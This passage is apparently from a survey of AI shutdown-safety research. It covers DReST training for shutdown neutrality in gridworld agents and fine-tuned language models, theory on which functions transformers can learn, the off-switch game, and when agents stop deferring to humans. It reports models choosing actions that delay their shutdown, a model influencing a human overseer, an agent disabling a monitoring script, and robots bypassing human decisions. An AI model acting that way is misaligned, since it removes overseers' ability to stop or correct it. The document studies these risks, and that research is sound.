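Two scores measure how closely an agent approaches POST. NEUTRALITY is the entropy of its choice of length $L$:

$$-\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l)\,\log_2\Pr(L=l)$$

With two lengths, this is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. An agent that chooses one of them 90% of the time scores 0.47. USEFULNESS is the share of the available coins $C$ that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

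$$\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}(C\mid L=l)}{\max\mathbb{E}(C\mid L=l)}$$

Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that any policy that maximizes expected DReST reward over a series of more than one run has maximal USEFULNESS and maximal NEUTRALITY. USEFULNESS is maximal because collecting more coins at a given length always raises the reward. A series of two runs illustrates why NEUTRALITY is also maximal. The multiplier in the first run is always 1. In the second, it is 0.95 if the agent repeats its choice of length and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that chooses long with probability $p$ switches with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half.

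The second part does not hold for every longer series, however. If an agent collects every coin it can and chooses long with probability $p$, its expected reward in run $i$ is

$$\lambda^{-\frac{i-1}{2}}\Big[p\,\big(1-(1-\lambda)p\big)^{i-1}+(1-p)\,\big(1-(1-\lambda)(1-p)\big)^{i-1}\Big].$$

With $\lambda=0.9$ and 64 runs, the values in Thornley and colleagues' main experiment, an agent that always chooses long earns a total of 18.8, and one that splits its choices evenly earns 66.9. But an agent that chooses long 70% of the time earns 67.6. Because it chooses short less often, the multiplier for short runs grows large, which increases its reward when it does choose one. With 32 runs and the same $\lambda$, the even split is best again, earning 32.7 against 30.6 for the agent that chooses long 70% of the time. The theorem therefore holds only for series up to a certain length, which depends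 on $\lambda$.

Even with such a limit, the theorem describes only the policy that earns the most reward, so researchers have to run the training to find out what it produces. Training may settle on a policy that small changes cannot improve, even though a better one exists, or the agent may never try the actions that would have earned more. The network also has to act in situations it did not meet in training, which the reward does not cover.

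### Agents in a single gridworld

In Thornley and colleagues' main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a shutdown-delay button, which adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 runs.

The ordinary agents pressed the button nearly every time, and scored 0.20 for NEUTRALITY and 0.94 for USEFULNESS. The DReST agents scored 0.99 and 0.90, and learned to collect coins about as quickly. Their NEUTRALITY score corresponds to roughly a 54–46 split between the two lengths, much closer to even than the 70–30 split that would have earned slightly more reward. A likely explanation is that the algorithm credited each choice only with the reward from its own run. It would then always have pushed the agent towards the length it was choosing less often,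 until the split was even. If so, training brought the agents closer to POST than the policy with the highest reward would have been.

A developer using DReST on a real task would often not know $m$, the best possible result at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by $m$ in a second game, in which one length led to a coin worth 1 and the other to a coin whose value they varied. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length 89% of the time, so the agents still randomised, though sometimes very unevenly. A lower $\lambda$ would widen the range. So a developer's estimate of $m$ can be wrong by a large factor without eliminating the randomness.

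These agents stored a separate set of probabilities for every situation in the game in a kind of lookup table, and Thornley and colleagues tested them in the same game they were trained in. The results show that training can produce a policy of the right kind, but a lookup table can't generalize to a new game.

### Neural networks and new tasks

Cullen and colleagues tested whether the behaviour generalises. They trained neural networks on many gridworlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on gridworlds outside the training set. They also fine-tuned two language models with about eight billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

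Cullen and colleagues trained the language models on 2,048 prompts, each describing a task and offering four options. In one prompt, the task is to write a policy memo for a think tank. The model can keep the default shutdown time and deliver a memo that scores 7 or 6 out of 10, or request extra running time and deliver one that scores 10 or 8. A model that satisfies POST chooses at random between the 7 and the 10, and never chooses the 6 or the 8. Each prompt appeared 32 times in a series, and DReST lowered the reward for whichever shutdown time the model had chosen more often. The models were then tested on 500 new prompts in the same format, about kinds of task that had not appeared in training.

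The table compares the DReST networks with networks trained with an ordinary reward, and the fine-tuned language models with the same models before fine-tuning. All scores come from gridworlds or prompts that were not in the training set.

| System | NEUTRALITY without DReST | NEUTRALITY with DReST | USEFULNESS without DReST | USEFULNESS with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
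| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen chose the long run 99.5% of the time and Llama 79%. Afterwards, Qwen chose it 49% of the time and Llama 50%, and both models almost never chose the worse option at either length.

The gridworld results are less clear, because different networks could have the same average NEUTRALITY. An average of 0.75 could come from a network that splits its choices between lengths about 79–21 in every game. It could also come from one that splits them evenly in three games out of four and always chooses the same length in the fourth, where it would have the kind of preference that POST forbids.

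Cullen and colleagues did not expect the DReST networks to be more USEFUL than the ordinary ones, but on new gridworlds they were. The ordinary networks did better on the gridworlds used in training. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising kept the DReST networks from memorising those gridworlds. Part of the difference may also come from how USEFULNESS is measured. In a given gridworld, an ordinary network always chooses the same run length, while a DReST network often chooses the other, and it may be easier to collect all the available coins in a short run than in a long one. Comparing the networks separately at each run length would show whether this contributes to the difference.

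### From random choices to Neutrality

The scores so far concern choices between runs of known length, but Thornley's argument that an agent will accept shutdown depends on Neutrality, which concerns uncertain lengths. Cullen and colleagues tested for Neutrality with another 500 prompts, including the one about a speech that may be cut short. In each prompt, making a later shutdown more likely raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length, so a Neutral model would not try to change the timing. None of the training prompts had involved probabilities.

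| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts on which influencing it was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before DReST | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama before DReST | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

This is a large change, given that the training included no mention of the behaviour. It is unlikely to be a side effect of making the models more random in general, since that would have moved both averages towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen's average went past 0.5 and Llama's moved further away from it.

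But Neutrality requires the probability of interfering to be zero, whereas on Thornley's definition a model that interferes 30% of the time still has no preference between interfering and not interfering. If each model faced ten such choices and made each one independently with its average probability, Qwen would leave the timing alone all ten times in only about 3% of cases, and Llama in about 8%.

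A developer could make the model always take its likelier option instead of drawing one at random. Interference would then nearly disappear on these prompts, but the model would violate POST because it would no longer randomise between known lengths. This might not matter in practice if, as Thornley argues, a deployed agent is never certain of its running time. Still, the developer could no longer derive Neutrality from POST and would be relying on the model having learned it directly.

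The models nearly satisfy POST on prompts like those in training, but they do not satisfy Neutrality. Thornley proves that POST and some other premises together imply Neutrality, so either one of those other premises fails in these models or POST fails on the new prompts. The most obvious candidate is the premise that an agent will not give up something it values to shift probability between outcomes when it prefers neither. One could test this premise without mentioning shutdown, by letting a model give up something it values to change the odds between two flavours of ice cream that it chooses between at random. If the model often does so, the problem is its general competence, and a more capable model might not have it. Thornley and colleagues plan to test this premise on agents built from language models.

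Cullen and colleagues also ran three controls with 200 prompts each, varying what the model gained or lost by influencing shutdown. Qwen behaved roughly as Neutrality predicts. It tended to influence shutdown when doing so raised its score at every length, was close to indifferent when it lost nothing by doing so, and was weakly against it when doing so lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length. It seems to have learned something closer to a rule against changing the shutdown time than to Neutrality. Thornley designed POST so that developers would not have to rely on such an aversion to interfering, although it may make a model look safer, and Llama did have the lower average in the main test.

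In an earlier version of the experiments, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, was told explicitly that it could make a longer run more likely by influencing a human overseer. DReST training lowered the rate at which it tried to influence the overseer from 91% to 47%. The drop is again large, but a model that does this almost half the time is far from Neutral.

### How far the tasks are from real shutdown

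In all these experiments, shutdown is the end of a game or a number in a prompt. Nobody tries to switch off a running system, and the models could not have prevented it. The prompts state the probabilities and the scores, so a model never has to work out for itself that an action would delay its shutdown, or what it would give up for the delay. An agent at work would have to work out both. For example, it might disable a monitoring script because the script slows it down, without treating this as a choice about when it shuts down.

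Models may also act differently from what their multiple-choice answers suggest. Zhou and Ackerman found that models stated consistent preferences but wrote no better when a preferred outcome was at stake. Cullen and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to each option's label, so the models could not reason before answering. Reasoning could help, since Tak and colleagues found that models follow the axioms of rational choice more closely when they reason first, but it could also hurt if a model works out that interfering raises its expected score and concludes that the user wants this.

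Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents and environments are simple, and plan to test DReST on agents that operate a computer, browse the web or work at a command line. They suggest that AI companies could apply DReST in their existing training environments after adding visible ways for the agent to change how long it runs, such as stopping early or requesting more time. The environments would have to be predictable enough for the agent to know how long each choice will let it run. The companies would also need to estimate the best possible result for each run length, though the experiment with unequal coins suggests a rough estimate would be enough.

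### What the design costs in performance

Thorstad objects that agents trained this way will perform badly. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by pressing a button, which gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, and if it can reach only one coin in the shorter game, it collects 1.5 coins on average instead of 2. It still scores the maximum for USEFULNESS, because it collects as many coins as it can in whichever length it chose. Thorstad adds that we can make the loss as large as we like by adding coins that the agent can reach only in the longer game.

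This is right in absolute terms. An agent that splits its choices evenly between two lengths still chooses the long run half the time, so its loss as a share of what the ordinary agent collects can approach a half but never exceed it. With ten lengths, of which only the longest is worth much, that share could approach 90%.

The language models show the same loss. If Qwen handles the policy memo as it handles the average prompt, its expected score on the memo falls from almost 10 before training to about 8.5 afterwards, while its USEFULNESS stays at 1.000. Cullen and colleagues report a small "training tax", but that term refers to the extra training steps their gridworld agents needed to reach a given USEFULNESS, not to this loss.

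Thornley replies that the coin-tossing happens only in training, because a deployed agent never faces Thorstad's choice between exactly two steps and exactly five. In uncertain settings, Neutrality+ lets the agent invest for later gains. The agent can also have almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, so developers can train it to care about whatever makes its work good.

This answers the example but only part of the objection. In an uncertain version of the memo task, the agent would no longer toss a coin. But if requesting more time took even a minute away from the memo and brought no benefit besides the extra time, the agent would never make the request, just as the speech-drafting agent never persuades its operator. The user could avoid much of this loss by setting a generous running time at the start, since Neutrality restricts only what the agent does to change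 the timing. The loss would be greatest in long projects where only the agent can tell that more time is needed.

Nobody can yet quantify the loss, because USEFULNESS does not measure it. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents for Neutrality and measure how well the agents pursue their goals overall, without adjusting for run length.

### Whether POST is easier to instil than alignment

For small models and simple tasks, the experiments largely resolve doubts about whether gradient descent can find a policy so unlike those that ordinary rewards produce, and whether that policy carries over to new tasks. After a single pass through 2,048 prompts, a model that had almost always chosen the longer run chose evenly on tasks it had never seen. Whether training can reach Neutrality is still open, since both language models moved towards it but stopped well short.

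A more basic doubt concerns the purpose of the design. POST is a safeguard for agents whose goals have turned out wrong. If training could reliably give an agent the right goals, the safeguard would hardly be needed, and if POST is as hard to instil as the right goals are, it will tend to fail in the same agents. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge this, and Thornley has given three reasons to expect POST to be easier:

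- Trainers can reward it accurately, because they can see how long a run lasted. They often cannot see whether a complicated piece of work was what people wanted.
- It is a simple condition, and simple conditions plausibly generalise better to new situations.
- It is permissive, because an agent can satisfy it with almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length.

The first reason is good for the tasks tested so far, but it weakens if an agent can start other agents, because it is then unclear when "the agent" has shut down. In a comment below the online version of their paper, Cullen and colleagues concede that POST alone does not rule out subagents, because an agent would create them if doing so looked good enough at every possible trajectory length. They add that exact copies would inherit the agent's neutrality, and that a Neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to hide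 what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

The evidence on the second reason is mixed. Random choice between lengths carried over almost perfectly to new tasks in the same format. But when the format changed, Qwen and Llama generalised differently from the same training, and Llama did not generalise as intended. Such misgeneralisation is what makes alignment hard, and it occurred here even though the condition was chosen for its simplicity. The third reason has the same weakness as counting the thousand controllers. Training isn't likely to produce preferences that satisfy POST just because many sets of preferences do, particularly when ordinary rewards favour longer runs.

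The claim that POST is easier to instil than alignment has so far rested mainly on Thornley's arguments. To test it, experimenters could train copies of one model for POST, for an aversion to resisting shutdown and for some more demanding standard of good behaviour, with the same amount of training for each, and then measure how well each trait persists in unfamiliar settings. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare POST with alternative conditions in this way.

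## Systems that exist on paper but are not learned

Training small models on simple tasks produced policies of the kind that DReST rewards. Theorists have also constructed systems that training fails to find. The best-studied of these compute PARITY, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The string 10110 contains three ones, so its parity is odd, and flipping any one bit would make it even. Evaluating a chain of negations, such as "not not not true", is the same task.

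Theorists have proved both an impossibility result and a possibility result about PARITY for the transformer, the architecture behind today's LLMs. Both results are misleading about what transformers learn.

A transformer represents each symbol of its input as a list of numbers, and adds further numbers that encode the symbol's position. These lists then pass through several layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a score for every position in the string, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the lists. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales a list $x$ as follows:

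$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

### Limits on attention

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that no transformer with "hard" attention, where each head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, computes PARITY at every length. Hahn shows how to fix a small fraction of the bits so that the heads attend to them and the output depends on at most $c$ of the other bits, where $c$ does not grow with the length of the string. In a long enough string, at least one unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output, even though flipping it changes the parity. The proof holds for parameters of any size.

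Real transformers use "soft" attention, which spreads the weight over many positions. Hahn thought hard attention was a reasonable stand-in because other researchers had found that heads in trained transformers often concentrate on a few positions. He also proved a weaker lemma for soft attention, that changing one symbol in a string of length $n$ changes the output by at most a constant divided by $n$. The lemma assumes Lipschitz continuity, meaning that each processing step can enlarge a small change only by a limited factor. Under this lemma, a transformer can still get every answer right, but its confidence must fall towards 50% as strings get longer.

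### A transformer that computes PARITY

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer with two layers that computes PARITY for strings of any length. It works like this:

1. In the first layer, a head gives every position equal weight. If the string contains $k$ ones, the average is $k/n$.
2. Each position $i$ also carries the number $i/n$. The feed-forward network compares the two numbers and marks the position where $i=k$.
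3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. Subtracting one head's result from the other's gives a positive number if the marked position is odd and a negative number if it is even.

For 10110, the network marks position 3 and answers "odd". When $n$ is even, the final number is

$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With $n=1000$ and $c=1$, the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak ran the construction on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes.

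Hahn's theorem does not apply to this transformer, because its heads average over all positions. His lemma does apply, which is why the transformer's confidence in its answers is so low. To raise the confidence, Chiang and Cholak add layer normalisation with $\epsilon=0$. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges $s$ to a fixed size, however small it was. No bounded factor can do this for every $n$, so the assumption of Lipschitz continuity no longer holds. In practice, developers always set $\epsilon$ above zero, which restores the assumption. With the common value of $10^{-5}$, each application of layer normalisation can enlarge a small difference by a factor of at most about 316.

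Chiang and Cholak then tried to train a transformer on PARITY. They gave it the same number of layers and heads as their construction, the same position numbers, and somewhat wider layers. It did not learn the task, and neither did any of the many variants they tried.

They illustrate the difficulty by varying only the parameter of the construction that computes $k/n$. Its correct value is 1. If a string contains 500 ones, a value of 1.002 makes the network mark position 501 instead of 500, and the answer flips. For other strings, the answer flips at other values. The error therefore rises and falls so rapidly around the correct value that gradient descent gets no useful direction from a short distance away.

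Someone who knew only Hahn's theorem would have correctly predicted that transformers fail to learn PARITY but misunderstood why, since transformers with soft attention can represent it. The construction that shows this would, by itself, have led them to expect a transformer to learn the task. Hahn's lemma is also a poor guide to which tasks are hard, because it applies equally to FIRST, the task of reporting whether a string begins with a 1, which transformers learn fairly easily.

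But the lemma led Chiang and Cholak to a real weakness. Transformers that had learned FIRST on strings of up to 10 bits did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000, because the other positions outweighed the first one. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ solved the problem. The same change improved a translation system trained on short sentences and tested on long ones, but only from 11.4 to 12.4 on a standard measure of quality.

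### Sensitivity and steep minima

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explained the difference between PARITY and FIRST using sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually. Its average over all inputs of length $n$ is the average sensitivity, $\mathrm{as}_n$, which is $n$ for PARITY and 1 for FIRST. For MAJORITY, which reports whether more than half the bits are ones, a single flip changes the output only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. With 101 bits, its average sensitivity is about 8.

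Attention averages over all positions, so a single bit in an input of length $n$ starts with an influence of about $1/n$. To compute a sensitive function, the network must amplify this influence, either with large parameters or by dividing by a very small standard deviation in layer normalisation. A slight change to the parameters can make that standard deviation several times larger, which removes most of the amplification.

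Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about sharpness. Let $S_{\rho,n}(T)$ be the average squared change in the output of a transformer $T$, over random inputs of length $n$, when its parameters move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. If the outputs are always $+1$ or $-1$, then

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ S_{\rho,n}(T)\ \ge\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T)}{n}\ -\ L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

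Here $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width, the number of values the network keeps for each position. The theorem requires $d$ to be more than 12 times $L$, which is usually the case. $\Omega(d)$ is a quantity that grows at least in proportion to $d$, so the last term is tiny in a wide network.

For PARITY, the right-hand side is close to 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. Any change to the parameters, however small, therefore makes the network do about as badly as that on long enough strings. The theorem also explains why training on short strings doesn't carry over to long ones. A network very close to a perfect solution can do well on 20 bits and still fail on 2,000. For FIRST and MAJORITY, $\mathrm{as}_n/n$ goes to zero, so the theorem implies nothing.

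Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random seeds for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For FIRST, MAJORITY and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Transformers can learn PARITY when every string has the same short length. In 39 successful runs at 25 bits, the error dropped suddenly to zero and sharpness jumped at the same moment. Hahn and Rofin discarded unsuccessful runs, so we can't use their measurements to estimate how often training fails.

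The theorem describes the loss landscape but does not prove anything about the path an optimiser takes through it. It applies only to encoders, in which every position can use information from the whole string. In most LLMs, a position can use information only from earlier ones, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits apply to these models.

### Better constructions and a stronger claim of unlearnability

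The constructions have since become more realistic. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) point out that every earlier one relied on something impractical. Chiang and Cholak's position numbers $i/n$ depend on the length of the whole string, which most positions in an LLM cannot access. Another construction needed hard attention and $\epsilon=0$. Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that uses soft attention and no layer normalisation. Its position numbers do not depend on the string's length, and it works whether or not positions can draw on later ones.

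They also prove that one layer is never enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt n$. Two-layer constructions exist, so the minimum is two. This impossibility result holds even for parameters of unlimited size and precision, so it covers any one-layer transformer of the standard form that training could produce. The four-layer construction fits real architectures much better than earlier ones, but that doesn't make it any easier to learn. Hahn and Rofin's theorem suggests that this is because an equally sensitive network with layer normalisation will be equally steep, however natural its design.

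In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study how much of the parameter space the solutions occupy. They count a transformer as computing a function only if its output stays at least a fixed distance from undecided at every input length. When $\epsilon$ is above zero, as in real networks, every transformer fails this test for every non-constant function once the strings are long enough. The result therefore does not separate PARITY from MAJORITY, which transformers learn well. It also doesn't contradict the four-layer construction, which only requires the right answer to score highest, by any margin.

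Their main theorem concerns $\epsilon=0$. If we draw a transformer's parameters at random from a bounded region, then with probability 1 it has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

inputs of length $N$ at which no single flip changes the answer, for all sufficiently large $N$. Here $D$ is the width. PARITY has no such inputs, so a random draw has no chance of hitting parameters that compute it at all lengths. FIRST has no such inputs either, because flipping the first bit always matters.

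| Function | Average sensitivity | Inputs where no single flip matters | What transformers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | $n$ | None | Short strings at best |
| FIRST | 1 | None | Strings of moderate length |
| MAJORITY | About $\sqrt n$ | Nearly all, if $n$ is large | Carries over to longer strings |

On these three functions, average sensitivity predicts the results of training better than the number of insensitive inputs does. Kövér and colleagues explain that their theorem concerns very long strings and that FIRST may fail only beyond the lengths people test. We can estimate a minimum for the theorem's "sufficiently large" length. For a transformer as wide and deep as Meta's LLaMA 7B (4,096 numbers per position and 32 layers), the formula gives about $N^{59}$ inputs. This exceeds $2^N$, the total number of strings of length $N$, until $N$ reaches about 535, so the theorem cannot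 apply to shorter strings.

Kövér and colleagues call PARITY and FIRST "provably unlearnable", but their proof is about random draws. They extend it to training by noting that exact Bayesian inference would leave anything with zero prior probability at zero. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference, and the difference matters because training can reach solutions that have zero probability under a random draw. For example, a number drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly 1, but gradient descent on $(\theta-1)^2$ with a step size of one half reaches $\theta=1$ in one step from any starting point. Their experiments are stronger evidence, because trained transformers kept much of the bias towards low sensitivity and failed at PARITY.

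### Supervising the intermediate steps

Recurrent networks, an older architecture, read a string one symbol at a time and update a memory at each step. They learn PARITY easily and generalize to longer strings. A transformer can do something similar if it writes down intermediate results. For the string 10110, it would write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each entry depends on only two bits, the previous entry and the next bit of the string.

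Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each such step stays below a fixed limit, however long the string is, so their theorem no longer implies a steep minimum. When they trained a transformer this way, sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits. The final answer is still the same function of the input, but the training data now contain the correct intermediate answers, so somebody has to know them.

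*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) bounds how badly a transformer can do on new strings after it has fitted its training data. For PARITY, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the string if the transformer answers directly, but only linearly if it writes out the steps.

Lintilhac and Shaikh build a transformer for the target function and calculate its sharpness and the size of its parameters. Their proof only requires training to find a transformer that fits the training data and is no worse on either measure, which need not be the one they built. In their experiments, trained transformers were about 100 times better on both. A possibility result can therefore tell us something about trained systems even if training never reaches the constructed one.

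The guarantee is weak. For one function of 20 bits, the fully proved version of the bound becomes informative only with about two billion training examples, although only about a million different 20-bit strings exist. A version that replaces one term with a measurement needs 8,192 examples. Both versions also assume that training finds a flat solution with small parameters.

### A theorem about training itself

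*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent can learn a function with a deep network only if some three-layer network, possibly an extremely wide one, can approximate the function at least weakly. "Weakly" means doing better than a trivial guess by a margin that may shrink as the problem grows, but no faster than one over a polynomial.

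This rules out some functions that deep networks can compute exactly. Malach and colleagues use an example from Matus Telgarsky, a function that splits the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^n$ equal stripes and alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ from one stripe to the next. With $n=20$ there are about a million stripes. A deep network can produce them by repeatedly folding the interval in half, since each fold doubles the number of stripes. A shallow network of reasonable size can barely do better than guessing.

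Gradient descent fails because the stripes cancel out. To decide how to change a parameter, it multiplies the target value at each input by the effect that changing the parameter would have on the output, then averages over all inputs. In a freshly initialised network, this effect varies smoothly with the input, so it is almost the same on a $+1$ stripe as on the $-1$ stripe beside it. The average is therefore close to zero, and after any feasible number of steps the network has hardly improved. The general proof replaces the stripes with any function that wide three-layer networks cannot approximate. Since such networks can approximate any smooth effect, the target cannot be correlated with the effect of any parameter. Malach and colleagues argue that multiplying the tiny gradient by a huge number would not help, because on a real computer the gradient is virtually indistinguishable from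 zero.

A large family of learning algorithms, those that use only approximate averages over the data, cannot efficiently learn parities over an unknown subset of the bits. Any two such parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so the learner gets almost no information from an average about which subset is the right one. The result doesn't apply to PARITY over all the bits, because the learner knows the subset in advance. Simple feed-forward networks learned that task for strings of a fixed length as early as 1986.

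A theorem of this kind is easier to apply than Hahn's or Chiang and Cholak's in one respect. It describes what a training procedure outputs, so no separate argument is needed that training will reach that system. The same is true of the proofs that gradient descent can fit a dataset perfectly when the network is large enough. But real training fits the assumptions only loosely. Malach and colleagues assume exact gradients, averaged over every possible input, whereas developers estimate gradients from small batches of examples. A similar theorem for small batches would be much harder to prove, because training on one example at a time can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm. Their proof also doesn't yet cover ReLU, one of the most common components of neural networks, and it allows the width of the three-layer network to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

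### Three obstacles, and whether they apply to safety

Training can miss a system that exists on paper, because the optimiser may have no path to it. The gradient may be almost zero, as with the stripes, or the loss may rise so steeply around the solution that gradients nearby don't lead to it, as with PARITY. Developers will usually notice, because the training error stays high.

The system may also occupy a vanishingly small share of the parameter space. This alone is weak evidence that training will miss it, because the trained Pythia 31M that Scherlis and Belrose studied also occupies a vanishingly small share. A small share matters more if nothing guides the optimiser towards the system.

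Finally, many other systems may fit the training data equally well. Hahn and Rofin demonstrated this with random functions of 10 bits. They trained transformers on at most 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, so at least $2^{512}$ functions agreed with the training data. The transformers consistently learned functions with lower average sensitivity than the true one, and more so when they had fewer examples. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, some on the true function and some on the function learned earlier. Those trained on the learned function had flatter minima. Developers can easily overlook this kind of failure because the training error is zero.

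The last obstacle applies to safety properties. The CoinRun agent and the DReST-trained Llama both fitted their training and then generalised in unintended ways. The same problem will arise for any property that must hold in situations too rare or dangerous to include in training.

The theorems about the other two obstacles cover only Boolean functions and a few artificial functions such as the stripes, and their conditions don't fit willingness to shut down well. Whether a message asks an agent to stop usually depends on a few words. Changing one character of an ordinary message hardly ever turns it into a shutdown request, so average sensitivity is low and at many inputs no single change matters. That removes two reasons to expect failure, and it is consistent with how easily small models learned to choose evenly between shutdown times. It doesn't show that training can reach a more demanding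 property such as Neutrality.

Developers could learn which obstacle they face if they can give a model the desired property another way, such as by fine-tuning it directly on examples of the right behaviour. They could then resume the original training and test the model as it proceeds. If the property survives, the main difficulty was probably finding it. If it fades while the training score stays just as high, systems without it fit the training equally well, and the developers need different data or a different reward.

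## The off-switch game and debate

Training has given small language models only some of the properties required by the theory of incomplete preferences. Researchers have also proved possibility results for other safety designs, with similar gaps between what they have proved and what training has achieved. One design, studied in the off-switch game, makes a machine unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off. Another, called debate, has two AI systems argue in front of a person so that the person can judge answers they could not have worked out alone.

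### Why an unsure machine lets a person decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$. It aims to do what is best for her, but it does not know $U$. It has three options:

- Act at once, for example by disabling its off switch first. This is worth $U$.
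- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

A rational person lets the robot go ahead if $U$ is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth $U$ or 0, whichever is higher. Since the higher of two numbers is never less than either of them,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

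The left-hand side is the expected value of waiting, and the right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options. If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth $+10$ and 0.4 to it being worth $-10$. Acting at once is worth $6-4=2$ and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth $0.6\times10=6$.

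Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times10-0.4e\times10=6-10e,$$

which is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4. The robot's own chance of being wrong, if it acts at once, is also 0.4. This is no coincidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with some probability $p$ above one half, waiting is worth $10p-10e$ and acting is worth $20p-10$, so the robot waits only if $e<1-p$. With equal stakes on both sides, it lets the person decide only when it considers her less likely to make a mistake than it is.

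Suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth $+10$, and the person would wrongly block it with probability $e$. The robot gets 10 from acting and an expected $10-10e$ from waiting for her decision, so it bypasses her if there is any chance she will err. If she never errs, waiting is just as good as acting but no better.

In practice, people make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with a function $\pi(U)$, the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

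$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on $U$. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling happened at random, like a lightning strike. Their example of a case where the second term should win is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

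Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the person's decision is a poor guide

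Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how little human error it takes to remove the incentive to defer. In his example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob treats every value of the booking between $-10$ and 90 as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer has a chance $\epsilon$ of being misleading, asking is worth about $40.5-41\epsilon$, so Rob books without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. Her answer might be misleading because she mishears the question, lies, or doesn't know what she wants.

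Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's answer before choosing, because under the usual assumptions of decision theory, free information never makes an agent's choices worse on average. But an agent that waits for permission gives up the option of ignoring the answer. If Rob were only getting information, then with a 2% error rate he could hear Alice say no and book the hotel anyway.

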